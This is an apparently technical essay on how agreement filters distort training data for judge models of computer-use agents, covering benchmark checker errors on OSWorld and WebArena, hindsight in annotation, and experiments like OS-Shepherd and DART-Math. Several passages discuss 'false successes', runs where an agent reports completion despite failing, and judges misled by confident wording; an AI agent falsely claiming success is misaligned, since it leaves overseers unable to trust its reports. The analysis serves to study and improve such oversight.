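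Whether this is a problem depends on what the trained model will see. SEAgent's judge receives the complete run, as GPT-4o did, so it can use later screens to assess earlier steps, but it will never receive the benchmark label. A developer who shows the annotator the label, as in the hint step of *STaR*, gets an explanation for every run, including runs whose screenshots don't settle the outcome. For those runs, the annotator has to justify a verdict that the evidence can't support, and the judge learns to sound certain in such cases.

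SEAgent's prompt avoids this by withholding the label, but filtering the rationales afterwards can have a similar effect. If the screenshots don't show whether the last click registered, the annotator can only guess. The filter keeps the rationales with correct guesses, even though they present those guesses as fact.

Hindsight is a greater risk for models that assess an action before the agent carries it out. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained such a model for web search, terminal and programming tasks. Their annotator saw the whole of a successful run and labeled each action as critical, exploratory or noisy (unproductive). It had to write its reasoning as if it knew only the history up to that point, and a second pass removed annotations that used later information, so only the label benefits from hindsight. The "exploratory" label keeps reasonable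 detours from being marked as noisy. The finished model scored 70.5% on a test of such labels, compared with 59.9% for the best general model, but the paper's main comparison does not isolate the effect of removing hindsight.

Lin and colleagues compared SEAgent's prompt, which shows the model the full run, with a prompt that shows only the run up to and including the action. Of the six models they tested with both prompts, two caught more bad actions with the full run. GLM-4.5V, for instance, caught 68% with it and 45% without it. The other four caught fewer, and one fell from 59% to 26%. Their conclusion that the full run leads to stricter assessments therefore holds for only two of the six models. The prompts also differ in wording and in whether they include the agent's code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of hindsight.

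### Filtering on steps instead of outcomes

The agreement filter can be defended even though it doesn't check everything. It removes every rationale that ends in a wrong verdict, and those are worse on average than the ones it keeps. The formula supports this, since the unsound share falls whenever $c$ is below 1. This defense leaves open how much a developer would gain by checking the steps as well.

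Filtering individual steps can greatly improve agent training. He and colleagues fine-tuned one agent on every step of the *WebSTAR* runs that GPT-4o had accepted, and another on only the steps in those runs that o4-mini rated as good. The second agent averaged 39.6% success across ten websites, compared with 29.9% for the first, with about half the training data. GPT-4o, which is known to be lenient, judged success, but it scored both agents.

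The step filter also makes mistakes. He et al. rated 100 random steps by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 73. Of the 47 steps that o4-mini rated acceptable, the human raters considered 11 poor. Of the 53 that it rated poor, they considered 16 acceptable, mostly exploratory steps that were not wrong. The filter still helped, probably because more than half of the unfiltered steps were poor by its standard.

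No equivalent experiment exists for SEAgent's judge, but the results for its agent suggest that the untested fields contain some useful information. Sun and colleagues' agents scored 21.8% on the five programs when trained with two earlier methods that used only the judge's success-or-failure verdict, and 32.2% when trained with rewards for single steps. The methods also differ in how they learn from a reward, so the step fields may not account for the whole gain. This result is compatible with the near-chance accuracy on *CUARewardBench*, because that test consists of deceptive steps and most steps in a run are easier to assess.

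Wan and colleagues found less benefit from precise step rewards. In the presentation program Impress, adding the average step score to the reward for the whole run raised an agent's success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. When they also gave each action its own score, for two agents in three kinds of software, success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. They do not explain why, but their judge found only a third of the error steps on CUAStepBench, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors. The average score for a run can still be useful despite many such mistakes, but a single wrong number in SEAgent's First Error Step field makes training penalize the wrong action.

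## When the benchmark's own label is wrong

The calculations so far have treated the benchmark label as correct, but checkers sometimes mislabel runs. When that happens, the agreement filter discards correct annotations and keeps those that repeat the checker's mistake.

### How checkers go wrong

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, includes the question "What's the closest national park to the largest city in Maine?" An agent may reply in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. Lù and colleagues explain that the checker marks this reply wrong because it accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park".

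If GPT-4o annotates the run and accepts the answer, its verdict conflicts with the label and the filter discards the annotation. If it overlooks the page that confirms the answer and rejects the run, the filter keeps the annotation, and the judge model learns a bad reason for rejecting a correct answer.

OSWorld has similar problems. The research group Epoch AI reviewed its tasks one by one, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes repairs by the benchmark's makers. The last example in the table comes from XLANG Lab and the others from Epoch AI.

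| Task | Problem with the checker | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Show rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th | It requires noon as the time of day, which the user never mentioned | Failure |
| Zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit" | It accepts any lower zoom level, even an unusable 10% | Success |
| Calculate a price from a table | It expects 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27 | Failure |
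| Find the cheapest hotel in New York | It looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, which a redesign would move | Failure |
| Join two data files | The task doesn't specify what to do with the header rows, so several results are valid | Failure, if the checker accepts only one of them |

People sometimes disagree about the right label. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align a text box on each of three slides. The instruction could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended reading.

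Checkers also miss side effects, because they inspect only the items their designers thought of. If an agent made DuckDuckGo the default search engine but also deleted the user's bookmarks, a checker that reads only the search setting would pass the run. If an annotator rejected the run because of the missing bookmarks, the filter would discard that annotation.

### How often the labels are wrong

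AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) compared checkers with expert labels across five web benchmarks. The checkers had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they marked 44% of the runs that experts considered successful as failures. At the paper's 27% success rate, this implies that about 16% of the checkers' success labels and 15% of their failure labels were wrong.

Such errors can change the ranking of agents. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a success rate of 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6% when scored by the checkers, but 33.3% and 42.3% when scored by experts. Experts also make mistakes. When a second annotator labeled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of them.

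No one has published a comparable count of wrong labels for OSWorld, but there are audits of its tasks. The tasks went through over 400 hours of checks before the first release in 2024. That release still drew about 300 reports of problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs. The repaired version appeared on July 28, 2025. SEAgent followed in August, so its filter probably relied on the older checkers. Its training runs also came entirely from Chrome tasks, which are especially exposed to changes on live websites.

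Epoch AI reviewed a later version and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One reviewer examined every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. About 10% of tasks depended on live data from the internet, so new errors can appear even if the benchmark doesn't change.

When 10% of tasks are faulty, the share of wrong labels can differ from 10% and depends on the agent, because an overly strict checker mislabels only successful runs. Suppose 5% of tasks reject every valid solution, and the agent is equally good at all tasks. If it succeeds 20% of the time, only about 1% of its failure labels are wrong ($0.01/0.81$). If it succeeds 90% of the time, 31% of them are wrong ($0.045/0.145$), and its official score is 85.5%.

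The second case is close to the present situation. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table, listed a top score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. XLANG Lab may have fixed more tasks since Epoch AI's review, so the share of wrong labels could now be lower. But a developer who collects failures from the strongest agents should expect more mislabeled runs among those failures than SEAgent's developers got from weaker agents.

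Xie and colleagues released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and it scores each task on many weighted checkpoints. A run counts as a full success only if every checkpoint passes, so small errors add up. If a task had 20 checkpoints and each wrongly failed 1% of correct runs, independently of the others, about 18% of fully successful runs would be labeled failures. The partial scores would at least help a developer find the checkpoint responsible.

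### Judges and checkers disagree

Disagreements between judges and checkers offer indirect evidence that a benchmark's labels may be wrong. For *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues ran their judges on three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checkers almost 90% of the time on mobile tasks and came within about six points of that rate on web tasks. On desktop tasks, they disagreed on about a quarter of the verdicts.

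Two sources that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of runs, even if they are never wrong on the same run. So on these desktop runs, the judges, the checkers or both must be less than 90% accurate.

The paper attributes the desktop shortfall to the judges' leniency, but concedes that checkers are imperfect and that the judges' real accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement figures. When a judge accepts a run that a checker failed, the judge may be too lenient or the checker too strict, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The same ambiguity affects the OSWorld result that 88% of judge errors were acceptances of failed runs, because the checker decided which runs had failed. The leniency on OSReward's own runs is better established, since people labeled those.

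### Filtering with two fallible verdicts

With only two possible verdicts, the annotator and the checker agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let $A$ be the annotator's accuracy, $C$ the checker's accuracy, and $t$ the share of runs that both get wrong. Both are then right on a share $A + C - 1 + t$, and the share of retained labels that are correct is

$$\frac{A + C - 1 + t}{A + C - 1 + 2t}$$

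GPT-4o's accuracy on OSReward is $A = 0.81$. If $C = 0.90$ and the errors are independent, $t = 0.19 \times 0.10 = 0.019$. Both verdicts are then right on 72.9% of runs, and the filter keeps 74.8%, so about 97.5% of the retained labels are correct.

The strongest argument for the filter is that labels on which the annotator and the checker agree are more reliable than the labels of either alone. The annotator is right 81% of the time and the checker 90%, but only 2.5% of the labels they agree on are wrong. A developer who skipped the filter and trained on the checker's labels would be using labels with a 10% error rate.

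The result depends on how often the annotator is wrong when the checker is wrong:

| Annotator also wrong when the checker is wrong | Runs kept | Correct labels among those kept | Correct annotations among those discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 100% | 34% |
| 19% of the time (independent errors) | 75% | 97.5% | 32% |
| 50% of the time | 81% | 94% | 26% |
| Always | 91% | 89% | 0% |

In the last row, the filter removes none of the checker's errors, and the retained labels are slightly worse than the checker's labels on all runs. The retention rate also rises as the labels get worse, so a high retention rate is not evidence of clean data.

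Whether GPT-4o and the checker make the same errors depends on what causes them. Exact string matching and wrong reference answers cause checker errors that are unrelated to GPT-4o's weaknesses. But if an agent zooms out to 10% and reports success, a lenient annotator may accept the run for much the same reason as the checker, because the spreadsheet did get smaller. Nobody has published the overlap for GPT-4o and OSWorld's checkers. Researchers could measure it directly on web tasks with AgentRewardBench, which has expert, checker and judge verdicts on the same runs.

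Strict checkers and lenient annotators tend to make different mistakes, so they are less often wrong about the same run. We can roughly estimate the filter's effect from the recalls of the checkers and the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench, if we assume that their errors are independent within successes and within failures. Out of 1,000 runs, the filter would keep about 754, and 97% of the kept labels would be correct.

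The drawback is that about half of the other 246 annotations would be correct, including around 100 correct acceptances of successful runs. The share of true successes would fall from 27% to about 20%, although GPT-4o's errors alone would hardly change it.

The deleted successes are also runs whose answers or methods the benchmark's designers did not expect, such as the full-sentence reply about Acadia. The judge model therefore gets few examples of unusual but acceptable runs, and some of those are labeled as failures. It can learn the checker's conventions along with the task.

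Repeated sampling lets more wrong labels through the filter. Suppose an annotator gets 15 attempts per example, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and each attempt is independent and right 81% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt matches a *wrong* label is then 96% ($1 - 0.81^{15}$). Nearly all of the checker's mistakes would survive, and the share of correct labels among the kept annotations would drop from 97.5% with one attempt to about 90%. Real attempts are less independent, but a developer who keeps asking until the annotator agrees still loses much of the protection against wrong labels. Telling the annotator the answer, as *STaR* does for failed questions, has the same effect.

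### Labels from another model

Some benchmarks, such as WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, use live websites and have no scripts to check the results. A model assigns the labels instead, with GPT-4o used for WebVoyager and o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web. An agreement filter on such a benchmark only tests whether two models agree.

If GPT-4o supplies both the label and the annotation, the filter removes almost only the verdicts that GPT-4o changes between attempts. At a flip rate of 9%, GPT-4o would be wrong on both attempts for an estimated 14.5% of the OSReward runs. The filter would keep 91% of annotations, and the share of correct verdicts would rise only from 81% to 84%. A different prompt or selection of screenshots might help somewhat more.

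Rosset and colleagues compared these benchmarks' labels with those from their own verifier. The last column of the table shows how many of the runs that their verifier marked as failed had been marked as successful by the benchmark's own model.

| Benchmark and agent | Success rate, benchmark's model | Success rate, new verifier | Failed runs accepted by the benchmark's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% |
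| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% |

The reference here is another model, not a human, and it rejected about a third of the Fara-7B runs that humans labeled successful. Correcting for the reference model's measured error rates puts Fara-7B's real success rate on WebVoyager at roughly 50–55%. The benchmark's 74.6% would still be far too high, and more than a quarter of its success labels would be wrong.

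The same correction gives GPT-5 a success rate above 100%, so the verifier must miss a smaller share of the stronger agent's successes. The corrected figure for Fara-7B is therefore only a rough guide.

Filtering for annotations that match the benchmark's label is least useful when that label is wrong. GPT-4o and WebVoyager's labels are both lenient, so both can count a failed run as a success if its final answer is convincing. The filter then keeps the incorrect annotation because it matches the label.

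### Disputed human labels

Most of these error rates use human labels as the reference, but people also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 AgentRewardBench runs that had ended within the step limit and that the original annotators had labeled successful. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one pictured with a phone screenshot.

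The paper calls this a false positive rate of 27%, but the figure is a share of labeled successes, not of failures. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 46%. The expert did not re-examine labeled failures in the same way, so the check could only lower the number of successes.

If the 27% rate applied to all labeled successes, and the checkers had correctly rejected every disputed run, their recall would rise from 56% to 76%, so they would still reject about a quarter of the successful runs. The checkers are therefore too strict even under this favorable assumption, but how much too strict is uncertain.

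Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success rather than carelessness. Lù and colleagues asked about side effects separately, so a run could count as a success with side effects if the agent bought the right product and several unwanted ones. Rosset and colleagues count the outcome as a failure if the agent makes an unrequested purchase, but they treat some differences as harmless, such as rounding $5.95 to $6.

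OSReward's standard marks a correct answer as a failure if the agent gave it from memory, while a checker that compares only the final answer would accept it. When the annotator and the benchmark use different definitions of success, their labels can disagree, and the filter will treat the annotator's label as a mistake. A developer can avoid some of these disagreements by giving the annotator the benchmark's definition, but the judge model will then learn that definition too.

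### Training and testing on the same benchmark

SEAgent uses OSWorld's labels twice, first to filter the judge's training data and then to test the finished judge. Sun and colleagues drew the training runs from 43 feasible Chrome tasks and report testing the judge on "all 339 feasible tasks", which therefore include those 43. The same two agents produced the runs for both purposes, and the paper does not describe keeping the two sets of runs separate.

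The overlap covers about 13% of the test tasks, which limits how much it can inflate the result. If the judge were 90% accurate on the other tasks and had memorized the Chrome tasks perfectly, its overall accuracy would be 91.3%, assuming equal numbers of runs per task. The effect on precision could be larger if many of the accepted runs were on Chrome tasks.

Results on other software give a cleaner test. The table compares the judge with GPT-4o and with the judge's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All three received the full sequence of screenshots.

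| Test runs | Precision, SEAgent's judge | Precision, GPT-4o | Precision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feasible OSWorld tasks | 73.9% | 74.6% | 20.0% |
| Professional and office software in OSWorld | 69.3% | 70.4% | 23.5% |
| AgentRewardBench | 71.6% | 72.1% | 25.4% |

The judge is within about one point of GPT-4o in every row, including the rows that exclude OSWorld's Chrome tasks. Its precision is lower on professional and office software than on OSWorld as a whole, but GPT-4o's precision drops almost as much, and GPT-4o was not trained on SEAgent's data. Memorization of Chrome tasks therefore explains little of the judge's improvement over its base model.

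The table can't show whether the judge also learned OSWorld's mistakes. If a Chrome checker wrongly fails a valid solution, an annotation that repeats the error can enter the training set, and the test then counts the same wrong verdict from the judge as correct. Testing on other software removes the repeated tasks, but OSWorld's checkers still produce the labels there.

Checker errors also lower the scores of good judges. A perfect judge would have a precision of only 55.9% against the checkers' labels in AgentRewardBench, because the checkers marked the other 44% of successful runs as failures. OSWorld's checkers may be more accurate, but some of the mistakes counted against GPT-4o in SEAgent's test may still be errors in the benchmark.

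## Whether the distortion harms the trained model

The most direct test of whether the agreement filter harms a judge model is to train the same model twice, once on the annotations that pass and once on all of them, and test both versions on unfiltered runs. *SEAgent* does not report this comparison. Neither does *OSReward*, which describes OS-Shepherd, a judge trained on the paper's consensus-filtered corpus.

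Even that experiment would not show how much the missing hard runs affect the model. The unfiltered set contains the annotator's wrong verdicts, so the filtered version could perform better despite having seen hardly any hard runs. A developer would also need to train a third version on the hard runs with correct annotations. The comparisons for these two trajectory judges changed several things at once, but a cleaner test of missing hard examples comes from mathematics.

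### SEAgent's judge compared with GPT-4o

SEAgent's judge nearly matched GPT-4o's precision on OSWorld, but its negative predictive value was further behind, at 90.5% against 95.2%. This means that 9.5% of the runs it rejected had succeeded, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4o.

Calculating recall from these figures requires the share of runs that succeeded, which the earlier estimates assumed to be 20%. Sun and colleagues' results for the untrained base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, support this assumption. Of the runs the model accepted, 20.0% had succeeded, as had 18.3% of those it rejected. If it judged every run, the overall share must lie between these two figures. The same method gives about 24% for professional and office software. These estimates may be off by a few points, because the method gives at most 25.4% on AgentRewardBench, while the published counts for the full benchmark imply 27%.

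| Test runs | Success recall, SEAgent's judge | Success recall, GPT-4o | Failure recall, SEAgent's judge | Failure recall, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All feasible OSWorld tasks | About 60% | About 81% | About 95% | About 93% |
| Professional and office software | About 34% | About 49% | About 95% | About 93% |

The judge is clearly stricter than the model that annotated its training data. On software that was not in that data, it marked only about a third of the successful runs as successful.

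The filter probably pushed the data in this direction too, but the estimated effect on the class mix is only two percentage points. A training set where four out of five runs failed could make a judge strict without any filter, and a 7-billion-parameter model may miss evidence of success that GPT-4o detects. The successes that GPT-4o rejected could still have been especially useful examples, since they would have shown the judge successes that are hard to recognize.

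The one experiment on the judge's training data removed the 1,000 descriptions of screen changes, which had never gone through the filter. Precision fell from 73.9% to 71.1% and negative predictive value from 90.5% to 88.4%. By the same calculation, success recall fell from about 60% to 50%. Unchecked text from GPT-4o therefore helped the judge. This doesn't establish that the discarded annotations would have helped too, because they contained verdicts known to conflict with the label.

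### What the agent's improvement can show

SEAgent uses its judge to reward an agent, and the agent did improve. Sun and colleagues tested several combinations of judge and training method on OSWorld's tasks for the code editor VS Code, using the benchmark's own scripts to measure success.

| Source of the reward | Training method | Success in VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | None | 13.0% |
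| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Imitating approved actions | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GRPO | 11.6% |
| SEAgent's judge | Imitating approved actions | 23.2% |
| SEAgent's judge | Imitation, with a penalty for failure actions | 30.4% |
| SEAgent's judge | GRPO | 34.8% |
| SEAgent's judge | GRPO, with a penalty for failure actions | 37.7% |

The agent's success rate nearly tripled with SEAgent's judge but fell slightly with the larger, untrained Qwen model as the judge. SEAgent's judge was also useful outside OSWorld. The method raised the success rate of a newer agent, UI-TARS-1.5, in each of four scientific programs, for example from 12.4% to 23.5% in a program for viewing molecules.

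These results show that the 860 annotations and 1,000 descriptions contain useful information. They do not show that the filter is harmless, because every judge in the table was either trained on the filtered annotations or had no such training. The untrained judge is also a weak baseline. On professional and office software, only 26% to 32% of the runs it accepted had succeeded, depending on how many screenshots it received. A judge trained on GPT-4o's unfiltered annotations might have beaten it just as easily.

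An agent's success rate is also not very sensitive to its judge's accuracy. In tests on professional and office software, about 31% of the runs that SEAgent's judge accepted had failed, yet the agent learned a great deal from the judge's rewards. The practice tasks start out easier than the test tasks, so the judge may have made fewer mistakes during training. Still, if an agent can learn from a judge that is wrong this often, a filter that lowers the judge's precision by a few points could easily go unnoticed.

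Chance variation would also hide small effects. The percentages in the table are consistent with 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the agent went from 9 to 26 successes in 69 attempts. With that many attempts, chance alone typically moves the success rate by about six percentage points. The final improvement, from 34.8% to 37.7%, is two more successful attempts.

The penalty for failure actions relies on the judge's First Error Step field, one of the annotation fields that the filter could not check. Success peaked at 37.7% with a penalty weight of 0.2, then fell to 26.1% at 0.5 and 23.1% at 0.8. If the judge often blamed the wrong step, a heavier penalty could lower success this way. But pushing a model strongly away from particular actions can also destabilize training when the labels are right, so the decline is only weak evidence of labeling errors.

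### What each training stage did for OS-Shepherd

OS-Shepherd provides the strongest evidence that training data can change how lenient a trajectory judge is. Sun and colleagues tested two open Qwen3.5 models before and after both stages of training, which were fine-tuning on the consensus-filtered corpus and then reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes. The table also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated most of the rationales.

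| Judge | Success recall, hard runs | Failure recall, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% | 79.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 83.7% | 36.9% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 88.2% |

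The 9B model's failure recall rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, so it caught 114 of the 198 hard failures instead of 28. It also wrongly rejected 27 more of the 86 hard successes. Balanced accuracy, which counts both changes, rose by six points, so much of the improvement in failure recall came from the model rejecting more trajectories of both kinds.

The paper gives no separate figures for the model after fine-tuning alone, but it describes what each stage contributed. Fine-tuning produced most of the accuracy gain, mainly by correcting the base model's tendency to accept nearly everything. Reinforcement learning made the model stricter but barely changed its overall ability to separate successes from failures. On the hard runs, however, reinforcement learning produced a larger shift than fine-tuning did. If that also holds for failure recall alone, fine-tuning on the filtered corpus had raised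 it to at most about 36%.

After training on nearly 100,000 filtered samples, the judge probably still missed most of the hard failures. A second stage with about 3% as many examples then changed the judge more than the first had. This fits the concern that filtering leaves too few deceptive failures in the data. It also suggests that a few hard runs can matter a lot, so even the estimated 90 runs that SEAgent's filter removed could make a difference.

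Sun and colleagues favor another explanation. The model learned the false successes less well than other samples during fine-tuning, and after inspecting individual cases, the team attributed this to the difficulty of the runs. The false successes used in the second stage had passed the consensus rule, so the filter had not removed them all. The first stage may have given false successes too little weight among so many easier runs. The second stage also changed the training method, from imitating a written judgment to earning a reward for the right verdict. To separate these causes, the team would have had to fine-tune on the 3,100 runs or apply reinforcement learning to a random selection.

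The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence against severe damage from filtering. On hard runs, where strong models often fail, OS-Shepherd-9B had about the same balanced accuracy as Gemini (61.9% against 61.6%), even though it learned mostly from runs on which Gemini and the other strong models had agreed. Over all runs, it was about two points behind Gemini. The second training stage may explain these results, so they don't show that a judge trained only on filtered annotations would do as well.

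Training also appears to matter more than size. On three outside benchmarks, general Qwen judges from 30 billion to 397 billion parameters were lenient, while both OS-Shepherd models were less lenient to a similar degree. On these benchmarks, as on the hard runs, training mostly made the judge stricter. The trained judge caught more failures but recognized somewhat fewer successes, and its balanced accuracy stayed about the same.

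### Restoring hard examples in mathematics

In mathematics, *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the share of hard examples. It began with MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of worked solutions produced by rejection sampling with the same number of attempts for each problem. In the part based on the competition problems of MATH, 51.1% of the hardest problems had no new solution left. The hardest level was the largest group in the original problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

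The discarded problems were not beyond the reach of language models. With more than 100 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics found the right answer to 90% of a sample of MATH problems. Tong and colleagues therefore used that model to build three datasets of about 590,000 examples each, from the same problems:

- The conventional version used an equal number of *attempts* per problem.
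- The uniform version aimed for 40 *correct solutions* per problem.
- The hard-weighted version aimed for more correct solutions the harder the problem was, up to 192.

They then trained four base models on each dataset. The averages in the table cover six mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns compare the conventional and hard-weighted versions on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K).

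| Base model | Average, conventional | Average, uniform | Average, hard-weighted | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% | 38.7% → 45.5% | 82.3% → 81.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 39.7% → 46.6% | 81.7% → 81.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% | 53.0% → 53.6% | 88.2% → 86.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% | 53.1% → 56.1% | 90.3% → 89.6% |

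The loss of hard examples harmed the two weaker models. Weighting the training data toward hard examples, without adding more data, raised their scores by nearly seven points on MATH and about 4.5 points on average, but it made all four models slightly worse on grade-school problems.

For the two stronger models, the average gain was only about one point. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems through earlier training on mathematical text. If so, newer models might lose little from a filter that favors easy problems. Whether the same is true of a judge model depends on what it can already do. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B was close to chance on OSReward's hard runs, so it looks more like the weaker models in the table, although the tasks are very different.

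The team also tried a less demanding remedy, which was to make sure that every problem in the conventional dataset had at least one correct solution. This barely improved results on MATH, which suggests that a model needs many examples of a hard type of problem. A judge model might therefore learn little from the few hard failures that survive filtering.

Two differences limit how far the experiment's results apply to the agreement filter. First, all three datasets contain only solutions with the right final answer, so the experiment measures the effect of the shift toward easy examples but does not test training without a filter. Second, lucky matches are much rarer with numerical answers than with success-or-failure verdicts. Extra attempts would bring hard runs back into a trajectory dataset, but many of the rationales for those runs could be unsound.

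### Does filtering make the data easier?

All of this matters only if the filter removes hard examples. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that selection by GPT-4o hardly changed the difficulty of a dataset. The dataset was meant to contain 900 Reddit comments about three false claims, split equally between comments that spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. GPT-4o suggested candidates from a pool of about 65,000 comments, and a human annotator accepted or rejected each one.

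The comments GPT-4o selected were compared with 900 random ones to check whether they were unusually easy. BART-MNLI, an older and smaller text classifier, averaged 0.62 confidence on the selected comments and 0.60 on the random ones. The difference is 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and anything under 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible.

This is weak evidence about the agreement filter. GPT-4o's labels did not have to match existing ones, so the procedure did not remove the comments GPT-4o misjudged. The measure of difficulty, BART-MNLI's confidence, is also doubtful, because BART-MNLI scored 0.33 on the selected comments, about the same as random guessing among three equally common classes. Lee and colleagues also did not train a model on comments chosen without GPT-4o. For comparison, the estimated halving of the share of hard runs in OSReward corresponds to Cohen's *d*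 of about 0.36.

A closer parallel comes from a study of LLM judges that choose the better of two chatbot responses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs with known human preferences and added misleading cues, such as a confident tone in the worse response. For nine of the twelve kinds of cue, they then kept only the altered pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment matched the human preference. This agreement filter kept 3,004 of 4,500 pairs (67%), although they used it to build a test set.

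The paper reports each judge's accuracy on the original pairs, before the team added any cues. The averages here are calculated from those figures.

| Judge | Accuracy on filtered pairs | Accuracy on unfiltered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 77% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 54% | 51% |

After pairs were filtered by one strong model's verdicts, other strong models also scored nine or ten points higher on those that remained. JudgeLM-7B, which was barely better than chance, gained little. Some other weak judges did better on the unfiltered pairs, but in two of the three unfiltered sets the better response always came first, which favors judges that tend to choose the first response. Part of the strong judges' gain may also reflect better labels, since the filter probably removed some pairs with questionable human labels.

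### Why similar accuracy can hide the harm

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a misleading cue turned a judge's correct choice into a wrong one. Two judges built on Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.1% and 83.0%. The cues misled the first on 23.3% of the pairs it had judged correctly and the second on only 11.4%. A judge model could match its annotator's precision on ordinary runs and still be much easier to mislead. SEAgent's published results compare precision and negative predictive value over whole sets of runs, so they would not show such a difference.

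The less easily misled of the two judges comes from a series trained on more preference data, cleaned more carefully, than the same developers' earlier judge. That earlier judge, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, was misled in 20.6% of cases. Zhou and colleagues credit the larger and cleaner data for the improvement. This supports filtering, since careful selection evidently does not have to make a judge easy to mislead. But the amount of data changed along with its quality, so the comparison does not show how much the cleaning contributed.

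The same team then trained judges of chatbot responses on pairs in which the worse response carried a deliberately added cue. These judges became harder to mislead and largely kept their general accuracy. False successes play a similar role in a trajectory dataset, and filtering with a lenient annotator removes many of them. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that this filtering harms a judge of agents, but measuring the harm would require training the same judge with and without the false successes.

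## Ways to measure and reduce the bias

That comparison requires the annotations that the filter rejects, so the first step is to save them. The developer has already paid for them, and storage costs almost nothing. For each one, the developer needs to store only the verdict, the benchmark label, the task, the number of steps and the agent's closing message.

### Measuring what the filter removed

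With these records, a developer can calculate the retention rate for any group of runs. The overall rate can hide which group has the main loss. For GPT-4o on OSReward, the overall rate would be 81%, but the filter keeps only 17% of the hard failures.

When runs are sorted by difficulty, counting a run as hard because the annotator misjudged it gives hard runs a low retention rate by definition. Sun and colleagues mostly avoided this in OSReward by starting from runs that human annotators had disagreed on. A cheaper method is to count false successes, which are failed runs whose closing message reports completion, since a small language model can pick them out. For a lenient annotator, the retention rate among false successes is probably the most useful single number.

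Retention rates by task can also expose broken checkers. If nearly all the annotations for one task conflict with the labels, whichever agent attempted it, either the annotator misreads the task or the checker is wrong, as with the question about Maine's national park. With about 20 runs per task and a typical retention rate of 90%, though, chance alone moves a task's rate by six or seven points. The developer should also list the tasks that lost every run, because the judge will never train on them.

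The finished judge needs a test on unfiltered runs from tasks that were not in its training data. Developers can create one by setting aside whole tasks before filtering. The test set can still contain near-duplicates of training tasks, so Sun and colleagues scored the similarity in meaning between every training instruction and every OSReward instruction, and found no overlapping pairs. They released the benchmark, so other developers can test their own judges on its 198 hard failures. With that many runs, a failure recall near 50% typically varies by about 3.5 points by chance, so the test would reveal a ten-point loss but could miss a three-point loss.

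Test results should show the direction of a judge's errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that judge whether a cited web page supports a claim. It reported *pass-rate drift*, the judge's pass rate minus the true one, and found that judges with similar F1 scores could differ substantially in drift. By this measure, GPT-4o is at +16 points on OSReward and GPT-5.2 is at −7. Drift can be zero when many errors in both directions cancel out, so results should also include the two recalls.

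### Reweighting the runs that remain

The filter retains each kind of run at its own rate $r$, so a developer can undo the shift by weighting each retained run by $1/r$ in training. This requires no extra work beyond bookkeeping. A calculation from the OSReward rates for GPT-4o shows that the result depends on how finely the developer divides the runs.

| Group | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | With weights by outcome | With weights by outcome and difficulty |
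|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard failures | 19% | 4% | 5% | 19% |
| Other failures | 37% | 44% | 52% | 37% |
| Hard successes | 8% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
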